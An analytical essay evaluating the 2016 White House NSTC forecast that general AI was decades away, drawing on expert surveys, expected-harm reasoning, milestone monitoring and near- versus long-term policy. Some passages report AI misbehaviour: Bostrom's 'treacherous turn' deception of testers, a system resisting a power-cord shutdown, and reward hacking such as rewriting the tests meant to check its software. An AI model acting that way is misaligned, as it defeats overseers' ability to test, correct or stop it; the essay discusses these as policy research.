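In May and June 2016, while the White House was holding its workshops, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a much larger survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to all 1,634 researchers with papers at two major machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies, or 21 per cent. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

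The combined forecasts gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years (by 2025) and a 50 per cent chance within 45 (by 2061). The 50 per cent date was two decades later than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, perhaps partly because the definition was stricter, but the 10 per cent date was close to the earlier one. A straight line between the new dates gives about 22 per cent by 2036.

The survey's estimates also depended on how the organisers asked the question, as AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows. They asked some people for the probability that high-level machine intelligence would exist within 20 years, and the median answer was 10 per cent. They asked others first about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then about the automation of all occupations within 20 years. This group's median answer was 0.01 per cent, a thousand times lower.

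Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, but of the automation of all jobs only within 122 years. These answers contradict each other. High-level machine intelligence means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and such machines could also do every job, so the automation of all jobs should come no later. Thinking about concrete jobs may have reminded researchers of difficulties they overlooked when considering the abstract definition. It may also have made them consider how slowly employers adopt new machines, although the question was only about what would be possible.

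Respondents' answers implied later dates when given a year and asked for a probability than when given a probability and asked for a year. Those asked when the chance would reach 50 per cent gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30 per cent. The two questions are logically equivalent, so forecasters with a settled opinion would have given matching answers.

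The answers also varied with where researchers had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with North American degrees expected it in 74. Citation counts and seniority made no clear difference. Officials who consulted mostly American-educated experts may have heard later dates than they would have from a worldwide sample.

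The respondents' forecasts varied a great deal, but according to AI Impacts, more than half of those who answered a question about disagreement thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about timing. This may explain why the NSTC reported a consensus, since officials who asked experts what their colleagues thought might have heard of more agreement than existed.

This survey somewhat supports the argument that general AI was remote. A typical researcher who was asked directly gave a 10 per cent chance of its arrival within the letter's 20 years, and one who had been thinking about jobs gave almost no chance. But I think the survey weakens the argument more than it supports it, because a government cannot base a confident claim that early arrival is very unlikely on answers that change a thousandfold with the wording.

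### How the forecasts moved

New surveys in the first few years after 2016 gave policymakers no reason to hurry. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed forecasts from 296 machine-learning researchers, most of whom answered in late 2019. They asked when machines would be better than the median paid worker at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2060. When they recalculated the 2016 results by the same method, they got 2058. They also matched 49 people who answered both surveys to their 2016 answers. This group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

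When the European Commission's experts were writing, surveyed researchers still generally expected general AI to be a long way off. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys going back to 1972, and every combined forecast in them fell after 2030. But researchers had come to expect AI to manage some individual tasks sooner. In 2016 they saw an even chance of an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034.

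The large change in forecasts came after 2022. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the date for an even chance of general AI fell from 2059 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, and then to 2042.

| When researchers answered | Survey | Even chance by | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
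| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | 2040 | About 27 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 2061 | 45 |
| 2017 | Walsh, AI experts | 2061 | 44 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | 2042 | 18 |

The definitions differ between some rows, but the four AI Impacts rounds, which began with the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, can fairly be compared with each other. The release of chatbots such as ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds probably explains most of the drop. Because the forecast date moved 12 years closer in about a year, it is a poor basis for a policy that takes longer than that to change.

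AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they miss almost two years of progress. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10 per cent replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. This could affect the results, since views of the future seem to differ inside and outside the companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth.

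The wording of the question still affects the forecasts. In the 2024 round, researchers who were asked about the automation of all occupations gave 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that different wordings produce substantially different results and that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field.

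The same review describes a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. They expected AI to have sizable effects on society by 2040, and the median expert thought it would be comparable to a "technology of the century". AI could have that much impact without being general, so the forecast neither supports nor contradicts the NSTC's dates.

### Has "at least decades" turned out to be false?

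The NSTC's forecast would be false if general AI, as the NSTC defined it, existed before October 2036, since "decades" means at least 20 years. Only half of those 20 years have passed. AI systems have become far more general since 2016, but there is no agreement that any of them meets the definition, and the NSTC gave no test for meeting it.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had worked on AI papers. Of these, 22.3 per cent said that general AI was already here and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an October 2026 report on the Romanian technology site Playtech. The poll was small, and its definition of general AI required only a broad range of intellectual tasks, so it is weak evidence that the NSTC was wrong. More than half of the respondents also thought that general AI would need a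 fundamental breakthrough.

The NSTC's forecast could therefore still prove right, but it is much less secure than it was. It holds if general AI does not arrive before about 2036, six years earlier than the latest AI Impacts date of 2042. If general AI arrives in 2032, the forecast will have been wrong by about four years.

"Very unlikely" is harder to judge, because unlikely things sometimes happen. If general AI arrives in 2034, the covering letter could still have been a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2016, and if it hasn't arrived by 2036, that won't prove the risk was small. But the claim of a consensus can already be judged an overstatement. Most experts thought general AI was decades away, but many of them also saw at least a one-in-ten chance that it would come sooner.

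## Is expert disagreement a good reason to wait?

Between 2016 and 2019, experts disagreed about whether superintelligence was dangerous and when general AI might arrive. But governments act on many disputed risks, so disagreement alone doesn't justify waiting. A government can safely wait only if a warning will come early enough for people to prepare.

The full argument for waiting has four premises: experts disagree about whether superintelligence is a real danger, nobody can yet obtain the evidence to settle the matter, acting without it has drawbacks, and signs of any real danger will appear in time for people to respond. No official document of the period made the whole argument. President Obama made the last claim in an interview, and the NSTC proposed a way to watch for such signs.

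### What the experts disagreed about

Some of the disagreement came from mistakes that anyone could have corrected at the time. In a 2018 paper on misinformation about superintelligence (collected in *AI and the Singularity*), Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, separated claims that were already clearly false from claims that further study might show to be false. His example of a clearly false claim came from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who called the concept of AGI "barely coherent" and said that as far as he knew nobody was trying to build it. A survey had found 45 projects trying to do so, including one at Harvard.

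Other disputes were harder to resolve, including some between people who took superintelligence seriously. Bostrom worried about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system learns to deceive its testers before they realise it is unsafe. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, expected a "sordid stumble", in which a system reveals its bad intentions while it is still too weak to hide them. Baum pointed out that only one could be right about any given system, and that nobody yet knew which was more plausible.

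Philosophers also disagreed about the intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argued that it rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth, and that the leading defences, by Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, do not overcome the case for scepticism. If he is right, nobody has shown that self-improving systems would quickly become far more intelligent than people. But a weak argument for rapid growth does not show that growth would be slow, and people could also lose control of a system that improved gradually.

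Researchers could have studied parts of these questions in 2016, even without a superintelligent machine to observe. In his submission to the White House, which MIRI excerpted, Bostrom called four topics "shovel ready". They were how to keep a learning system behaving as intended when people can check its work only occasionally, and how to stop systems from resisting interruption, finding unintended shortcuts to their goals, or misjudging what their users want. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, wrote that public funding could help researchers address such problems before they had to react to serious trouble.

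Results on these topics could have shown whether control was easy or hard in simple systems, which was part of what the experts disagreed about. They would not have proved that superintelligence was coming. A government that waits for better evidence therefore has a reason to fund the research that might produce it.

### What early action would cost

Those who argued for patience in 2016 mostly worried about harm to useful technology. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center told the White House that officials should not talk about runaway AI as if it were a known risk when nobody could quantify it. He listed possible benefits of advanced AI, such as better screening for autism. Stephen Smith, writing for the AAAI, feared that "false perceptions of threat" would lead governments to curtail research.

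Smith doubted the prospects of superintelligence, but he still thought that losing control of AI systems was a problem and called for urgent work on safety. In the same submission, he asked for funding for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and suggested that the government consider limiting how fast and how widely AI systems could make decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them.

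The losses from acting early depend on the action. A research programme costs money, but it can end if it proves unnecessary. A ban on a class of AI systems could delay medical advances, and the companies and patients harmed by the delay might never recover what they lost. The potential losses from early action are therefore a strong objection to a ban but a weak one to research.

### The reply from expected harm

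A danger can deserve attention even if it is improbable, as the European Commission's expert group implied when it paired a "very low" probability with very high harm. Applying this reply to a decision about waiting takes four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that dangerous superintelligence will arrive
- *L*, the loss it would cause if nobody had prepared
- *e*, the share of that loss that preparation would prevent
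- *w*, the probability that a warning would come early enough for people to prepare just as well later

The expected gain from preparing now instead of waiting is then *p* × (1 − *w*) × *e* × *L*.

Suppose *p* is 1 per cent, *w* is 90 per cent, *e* is 10 per cent and *L* is $10 trillion. The gain is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion, so any early programme that costs less is worth having. If the chance of a timely warning rises to 99 per cent, the gain falls to $100 million. If a timely warning is certain, the gain is zero and the government loses nothing by waiting.

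Disagreement alone does not reduce the gain. If half the experts put *p* at 2 per cent and the other half put it at zero, an official who trusts both halves equally should use 1 per cent, which gives the same $1 billion. To justify waiting, the official needs a reason to think that *p* is low, that preparation would not work, or that a warning will come.

### When the probabilities are guesses

This calculation is weak because nobody has measured the quantities in it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record, and that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI. They did not argue that the danger was zero.

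Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have data on many similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. No earlier case resembles the arrival of superintelligence closely enough to support such an estimate, and no theory of technological progress is as reliable as the physics of asteroids.

A forecaster's record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second forecaster badly exaggerates every very rare risk, but this hardly affects the scores. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better.

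Their main evidence came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the specialists gave figures too close to zero to read on the chart.

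With the other illustrative figures unchanged, early preparation is worth $3 billion using the experts' median and $380 million using the specialists' median. Either figure would justify a modest research programme. The size of the loss is a more serious problem. If someone valued the loss from human extinction at a million times the $10 trillion in the example, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would justify spending $100 million, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance. Almost any precaution would then look worthwhile, including precautions against made-up dangers.

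If a tiny chance of disaster is enough to justify stopping AI, the same reasoning can justify hurrying, because there is also a tiny chance that a safe superintelligence would avert some other catastrophe. Baum noted in a summary of his Global Catastrophic Risk Institute paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, that false beliefs might prevent people from building such a system. Officials therefore cannot use this reasoning to choose between the two policies.

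Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when a policy takes something away from people. They argued that a government must justify its use of power to the public, especially when it burdens some people more than others, and gave the example of a restriction on publishing AI models for anyone to use. A company that loses its business because of such a rule deserves a better reason than a guess. Paying researchers to study interruption does not restrict anyone in this way.

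Doubts about numerical estimates also apply to reassuring ones. If an estimate of 10 per cent can't be justified, neither can "very low", the phrase the European experts used. An official who accepts this objection should stop relying on any probability estimate and look for measures that make sense across a wide range of probabilities. Cheap research and monitoring fit that description better than a ban or doing nothing.

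### Who gains from doubt

If policy must wait for experts to agree, anyone who dislikes the policy has a reason to prolong the argument. *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, an earlier paper by Baum, discusses the possibility that people might deliberately spread doubt to avoid regulation of the AI industry or to protect research funding, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. One precedent is the tobacco industry, which was taken to court over what it had told the public about smoking.

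In 2018 Baum found "only hints" of such behaviour by AI companies, though he thought AI's profitability could lead to much more of it. He took no position on whether the sceptics were right. Thorstad's sceptical argument about growth is ordinary scholarship, and readers can check it without asking who benefits.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, is a more doubtful example of expert disagreement. Tim Day of its technology centre told the White House that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient, with a will of their own. This misdescribes the argument that worried Bostrom, which is about what a capable system would do to achieve its goal, whether or not it is conscious. Day may have sincerely misunderstood the argument, as many people did, but his mistake suited an organisation whose members were buying and selling AI. An official who counted his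 submission as expert disagreement would have overestimated how much experts disagreed.

Warnings about superintelligence can also serve the interests of the people who make them. According to Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and political energy in several countries has gone into speculative future systems even though some laws address present harms. A company that says its technology might overpower humanity is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. Motives are therefore a reason to examine either side's claims more closely, but they cannot show which side is right.

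Baum recommended that experts try to build a consensus and publicise it, because people tend to believe claims that experts agree on. This might help with claims that evidence can already settle, but it would help less with the treacherous turn, because an AI system might already be deceiving its testers by the time everyone agreed that it could.

### How much warning is enough

The case for waiting depends mainly on timing. Waiting is safe only if the first convincing sign of danger comes early enough for people to agree that the sign is real and prepare an effective response.

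Suppose a warning sign appears eight years before a reliable method of control is needed, and developing that method takes six years. A government that starts at once has two years to spare. If it waits three years while experts argue about what the sign means, it finishes a year too late. Officials who wait for a sign because experts disagree can therefore lose the warning time to the same disagreement.

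Obama stated the assumption about warning explicitly in his October 2016 *Wired* interview, saying that "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". He accepted that general AI might never arrive, but gave no reason to expect that people who saw it coming would have enough time to figure it out.

Joi Ito of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who took part in the interview, gave a reason to expect a warning. According to an extract from the Future of Humanity Institute, Ito said that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, but that it would take "a dozen or two different breakthroughs", and that people could monitor when these were likely. If he was right, a government could count the breakthroughs as they came. But nobody had a list of them. A researcher who does not know how to build general AI cannot say how many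 breakthroughs are missing, and some might prove unnecessary if existing methods work well enough on bigger computers.

Obama jokingly replied that somebody would have to stand "close to the power cord" and pull it out when they saw general AI about to happen. This is a real plan, but it works only if that person recognises the moment and the system is running in one place where they can switch it off. Software can run as copies in many buildings. A system with an incentive to resist interruption would also try to make pulling the cord ineffective.

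President Obama had told his national security team not to worry "as much yet" about machines taking over the world, and to worry instead about hostile people using AI to break into computer systems. His example was an algorithm whose only job was to penetrate nuclear codes. Such an attack doesn't require general AI and could arrive without decades of warning, so it was reasonable to deal with that danger first, but this didn't mean that work on the risk of machines taking over could wait until afterwards.

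### Would progress be gradual enough to see?

Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the NSTC subcommittee, later wrote a post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, explaining why he doubted an intelligence explosion. His first argument was mathematical. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time; money that earns 1 per cent a year, for example, doubles about every 70 years. In a true mathematical singularity, the doubling time would keep shrinking until it reached zero. Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting that, and wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially.

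A commenter, Paul Christiano, disagreed. He pointed out that the human population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and finally 1 per cent. That would have cut the doubling time from about 70,000 years to 70. He accepted that growth could not speed up forever, but thought the important question was whether it could speed up much more. His argument was stronger on this point, because a society can lose control of a technology long before its growth becomes infinite.

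Felten also cited evidence from chess, which Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) reproduced. Chess skill is measured by Elo rating, and a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time. Over more than 30 years, chess programs' computing power and algorithmic efficiency had grown exponentially, but their ratings had risen only linearly. If general intelligence behaved the same way, even very fast growth in computing would produce steady progress that people could follow.

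The straight line is less reassuring than it looks, because each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8. Steady gains in rating therefore mean exponentially growing odds of beating any particular person. The programs' ratings also kept rising after they passed the best human players. At a hypothetical rate of 50 points a year, a program would go from 200 points below the world champion to 200 above in eight years, and its expected score against the champion would rise from 24 to 76 per cent.

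Chess partly supports the idea that there would be a warning. Anyone who plotted chess ratings in the 1980s could have estimated when computers would overtake people. But that estimate depended on an agreed measure of skill, which general intelligence lacks, so the NSTC's milestones had to serve as a substitute.

### The plan to watch for milestones

The National Science and Technology Council devoted three of its recommendations to monitoring. It gave the job to its own AI subcommittee and called for updates to "the list of milestones" as knowledge advanced and expert consensus changed (Recommendation 10). It also asked the government to monitor AI in other countries (Recommendation 11) and asked industry to keep the government informed about its general progress, including the likelihood that it would reach milestones soon (Recommendation 12).

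The NSTC also suggested that officials could survey experts often enough to detect changes in opinion, or use prediction markets, in which people can make money from accurate forecasts. They could also look for trends in patents and scientific papers. These methods would have been cheap, and useful whether or not superintelligence was a danger.

The plan had gaps that made it easy to neglect. It set no dates and named no milestone that would require a particular response. The report refers to a list of milestones but contains only three kinds of answer from researchers, with a few examples. The subcommittee had to inform senior officials but only to "consider" informing the public. The administration that wrote the recommendations left office three months later, and outsiders had no published schedule or list to check whether its successors were following them.

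Relying on expert consensus to update the list was another weakness. Monitoring was meant to help a government when experts disagreed. If the experts also disagreed about which achievements mattered, the subcommittee would have had no agreed list to work from.

### Which milestones has AI reached?

The NSTC's researchers described three routes to general AI, each with its own signs of progress. The clearest progress has been in transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn another much faster. The NSTC's example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

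Part of this came in November 2016, a month after the report, when Google researchers described a model that could translate between Japanese and Korean, although they had trained it on those languages only in pairs with English. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt many new language tasks when given a few examples in its instructions. By 2026 ordinary chatbots could translate Chinese into French and write Russian verse on request.

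These chatbots were trained on a great deal of Russian, so by a strict standard their poems are not a pure case of transfer from English and Spanish. But new tasks have become much quicker to learn, which is what the NSTC asked for. A user can now explain in one sentence a task that would have required a separate research project in 2016.

The second route was the unification of methods, and the NSTC's milestone for it was a single method that could cover a larger range of uses than before. In 2016 engineers generally used different techniques for translating text, recognising images and playing games. The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, has met the milestone. Developers now use it for text, images, speech and computer code, and often combine several of these in one model. The milestone was a good prediction, but it makes a poor alarm because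 it was not met on any single day.

The remaining route was success at broader and less structured tasks, and the example was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning. Progress on such tasks has been faster in software than in robotics. AI systems can now write a program from a loosely worded request, test it and correct their own mistakes. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in, though it did not always succeed. This was real progress, but still well short of a person who can clean any room in any house.

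A housecleaning robot would be a late and unreliable warning of superintelligence. The NSTC defined general AI by cognitive tasks, and a system could match people at all of those without being able to clean a house. An official who waited for the robot might miss a system that could already write software and design experiments.

People who saw these milestones pass disagreed about what they meant. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, described AI as "arguably a more incremental evolution" in the growing role of mathematics and data in modern life. It argued that celebrated scientific discoveries by AI owed more to the scientists who had recast old problems in a form that suited the machines. This was a fair point about many systems of the time, though AI agents have since taken over more of the work. The disagreement also shows that Obama's plan needed more than visible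 benchmarks, because informed people could see the same achievement and disagree about whether it was a sign of anything to come.

A milestone is most useful when officials decide in advance how they will respond to it. For example, they might have promised to double spending on control research once a single model could handle translation, programming and image recognition. The NSTC attached no such promise to any of its milestones, so reaching one did not automatically lead to any action.

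### Secrecy

The NSTC's worry about commercial secrecy has partly come true. In 2016 academics and companies still published most basic research. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

Even when companies keep their methods secret, outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, and companies have a commercial reason to advertise their best results. In some ways the public can see more of AI's abilities than it could in 2016, when few people outside a laboratory could try the leading systems.

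But a company's most capable model may not be on sale yet. If a company uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, everyone outside loses six months of warning. Those months matter most if the model is helping to build its successor, because work on the successor may be well advanced before anyone outside has tested the first model. Recommendation 12 would have reduced this delay, but only for companies that chose to tell the government what they had.

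## Would policies for present-day AI risks have covered the long-term ones?

The coverage argument, that policies for present-day AI risks also prepare for long-term ones, is the strongest of the three arguments for deferral because it needs neither a forecast nor agreement among experts. However, it depends on three conditions. Skills and institutions built for present risks must stay useful when AI is far more capable. There must be no important measure that a government should adopt early only if the fears about superintelligence are justified. And someone must fund research on the longer-term problems in the meantime. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) asserted that work on present risks would build the necessary capacity and that the policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, and it recommended research on the longer-term problems.

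### Problems that weak and strong systems share

The best evidence for the argument comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper the NSTC quoted at length. Its first author, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the White House workshop on safety and control. The paper describes five ways a learning machine can do harm without malice, using a cleaning robot as the example. The last column of the table adds an invented case of each problem in a more capable system.

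| Problem | Cleaning robot | More capable system (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster | Cuts off a town's electricity to raise a network's total output |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess | Rewrites the tests that are supposed to check its software |
| Scalable oversight | Has to decide what to throw away when it can seldom ask the owner | Makes thousands of research decisions for each one a person can review |
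| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Learns about a computer network by trying commands that damage it |
| Distributional shift | Uses factory cleaning methods in an office | Gives advice in a war after training only on peacetime data |

Several of these problems are cases of goal misspecification, in which the stated goal is not quite what people wanted. Conn reported a real example that came up at another of the White House events. An early version of a traffic-light control program did not account for pedestrians. She warned that such an oversight could matter much more as AI advanced.

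Organisations with different worries supported this research. In one of the submissions that MIRI collected, X, a sister company of Google that develops experimental technology, called these the right technical challenges for making better and safer products. The Future of Life Institute, which worried about catastrophe, asked for more funding for the same agenda. Amodei thought the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term AI, according to *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018).

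Later research also supports the idea of overlap. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Amodei taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better. The team didn't have to define a backflip precisely. Companies later used the same approach to make chatbots follow instructions, so work on a problem that concerned long-term safety researchers also improved ordinary products.

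But a solution to the oversight problem that works for one system may not work well for a more capable one. Choosing between clips works because people can recognize a good backflip. They would find it much harder to choose between two designs for a new drug or two long computer programs, especially if the system had learned to make its work look good.

Testing has a similar limit. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the White House workshop that the most effective protection was to list the possible bad outcomes and build a specialised test for each. The NSTC gave the example of a photo-captioning program that had put a racist label on some pictures of dark-skinned people, although tests had shown that it was accurate on a high percentage of all photos. A specific test of how it labelled faces might have caught the fault.

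Moore's method depends on people thinking of the bad outcome in advance. Andrew Critch, a contributor to MIRI's collection, warned that general AI might find "creative" ways around its designers' constraints. He wanted researchers to learn the habits of computer security specialists, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. In his view, machine-learning researchers did too little of this because their field had advanced by building things and seeing what happened.

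Researchers also disagree about how much the failures of present AI systems reveal about those of future ones. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) identified this as a possible source of division among people who work on AI policy. Some may see current faults as small versions of later problems, while others may think the comparison goes too far. The argument that policies for present-day risks would have covered long-term ones is much stronger if the first group is right.

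### Skills, institutions and authority

Six days before the NSTC published its report, Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people did not have to choose between near-term and long-term dangers. He compared a drone that is meant to kill terrorists but also kills civilians with a superintelligence that is meant to work on the stock market but physically attacks people. In both cases, the harm is a side effect of the machine pursuing another goal. He also thought that governments had little capacity to make good AI policy, partly because computer scientists had little tradition of working with them and AI companies paid much better, and that improving this capacity would help with both kinds of danger.

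Baum later explained how such benefits might last. Legal scholars had already started to learn the technical details of AI because of near-term disputes, and that knowledge would still be useful later. If researchers came to see concern for society as a normal part of their work, this attitude might survive until today's long-term AI became near-term AI. He also favoured rules general enough to outlast changes in technology, such as a duty to choose the design that benefits society more. However, an inspector would struggle to tell whether a company had broken such a rule.

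Even Bostrom and colleagues, who focused on superintelligence, advised policymakers to invest more in solving existing problems of global coordination, because this would give them institutional experience for larger ones. For example, a government that had negotiated a working agreement on autonomous weapons would know more about verification, and about the other governments, when negotiating over something more dangerous.

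Experience regulating AI in one industry carries over less well to general systems. A transport regulator learns how to test whether a car drives safely, but a general system has no single use to test, and its most dangerous ability might be one that no agency is responsible for. The NSTC's advice to start from existing rules would have spread AI expertise across many departments without making any of them responsible for a system that could do all their work.

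Officials need legal authority as well as expertise. According to Conn, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith asked at the first White House workshop who would decide when an AI was safe enough to release. An official who understands reward hacking may still have no legal right to inspect a company's system or delay its release. Policies for present risks provide that authority only if legislators write them broadly enough.

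### What MIRI recommended in 2016

MIRI was among those who most feared superintelligence, yet on regulation it wanted much the same near-term policy as the government. This suggests that, on regulation at least, long-term risks did not call for a different near-term policy. In MIRI's submission to the White House, Nate Soares wrote that "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space", because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and because AI research could save lives and solve social problems in the near future.

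He asked instead for research that combined machine learning, software verification and the mathematical study of decision-making systems. He wanted strong guarantees about how advanced AI would behave, because he expected such systems to pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals did not match what people intended. MIRI later called the NSTC report's policy recommendations on general AI "reasonable".

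This is strong support for the NSTC's claim about regulation in 2016, since MIRI had good reason to object if it thought the government was neglecting an urgent law. But MIRI praised the recommendations, which included long-term research, without committing itself to the NSTC's opinion that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Soares also recommended that policymakers in the long term encourage AI developers to cooperate, perhaps across countries and companies, to discourage a race. Someone who saw no danger in superintelligence would have much less reason to recommend this.

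MIRI's advice also changed as AI advanced. By 2024 it was calling for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. Its earlier and later positions are consistent if the right policy depends on how capable AI has become. But in that case, a match in 2016 between policies for present-day and long-term risks is little evidence that they would still match ten years later.

### Measures that depend on the fears

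The NSTC did not compare any actual policies, but four measures that people later proposed for advanced AI make a comparison possible.

| Measure | Value if the fears are groundless | Added value if they are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report very large training runs to the government | Small, mostly statistics and planning for electricity use | Officials learn who may soon have a much more capable system |
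| Companies test for dangerous capabilities before release | Moderate, since tests can also reveal help with hacking or weapons | Officials learn whether people could still restrain the system |
| Companies protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Moderate, since weights are valuable trade secrets | Nobody can copy a dangerous system to a place where its makers cannot switch it off |
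| States agree on limits to the development of advanced AI | Small for most ordinary products | States can slow down together without fearing that a rival will overtake them |

All four measures have some value even if superintelligence is a fantasy. An official who worries only about criminals would still want AI companies to test whether their models help people break into computers, but would accept weaker tests, cheaper security and no treaty. Policies for present-day and long-term risks therefore differ in strength as well as in content, and the NSTC's phrase "almost exactly the same policies" does not distinguish between light and strict versions of a measure.

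Bostrom and colleagues explain most clearly where the difference comes from. They assumed that superintelligence was coming this century, without arguing that it was likely, and asked what would then be special about policy, which is half of the comparison the NSTC needed. They expected the problems to differ in many respects from those that dominate discussion of near-term AI.

Superintelligence poses a special danger of a race between developers. Those who want to be first may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for a control method to be installed and tested, or reject a method that slows their system down. Privacy and liability rules do little to prevent this, because a developer who expects an enormous advantage from winning can treat fines as a business cost. Bostrom and colleagues also thought superintelligence might help people discover a cheap, easily built way to destroy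 humanity. Preventing that could require more surveillance and international cooperation than governments would accept for any present-day AI product.

A machine that improves quickly might also not leave governments the years it often takes to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Bostrom and colleagues therefore wanted governments to be able either to make and enforce global decisions fast or to slow development down. Routine regulation of AI products does not give officials practice at either.

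The risk also falls on people who never agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the danger from someone else's superintelligence. They concluded that she should also share the benefits.

This also affects how much protection is worth buying. Suppose that the theft of a model's weights would cost its owner $1 billion and everyone else $100 billion, and that a security programme would lower the chance of theft by one percentage point. The programme is worth $10 million to the owner but $1.01 billion to the world. A company protecting its trade secrets would therefore buy some security, but far too little.

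The NSTC's best defence is that it was writing about the "near-to-medium term". In 2016 there was no model whose weights could threaten the world, and a treaty on general AI would have had little to regulate. All four measures might have been right for 2026 but premature in 2016. This defence works well for strict versions of the measures, but each also has a modest early version. For example, the government could have started collecting figures on the computing power companies used for training. OpenAI published such figures in 2018 and estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three to four months since 2012. Officials who had followed that trend would have been better able to decide when to make reporting compulsory.

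A few extra measures can also matter more than their number suggests. Suppose a government would adopt 20 policies if the fears were justified and 19 of the same policies if they were not. If the twentieth policy would prevent half of the long-term harm, a government that leaves it out has not adequately covered the long-term risk.

In some cases, reducing present-day risks conflicts with reducing long-term ones. The NSTC suggested that developers could publish some or all of a system's technical details so that outsiders could reproduce it and look for unfair treatment. That is sensible for a program that decides who gets a loan, but publishing the details of a very capable model could help a thief or a reckless competitor. Officials can publish one system's details and protect another's, but they then have to decide which systems are dangerous. They would not need to make that decision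 if policies for present-day risks also covered the long-term ones, as the coverage argument claims.

### The debate over near-term and long-term concerns

Researchers argued about much the same issue among themselves. Baum called the two sides presentists, who wanted attention for existing AI, and futurists, who wanted it for AI that might transform the world. He thought they should stop arguing about which was more important and do work that would help with both. For such work, he wrote, "either position yields the same prescriptions".

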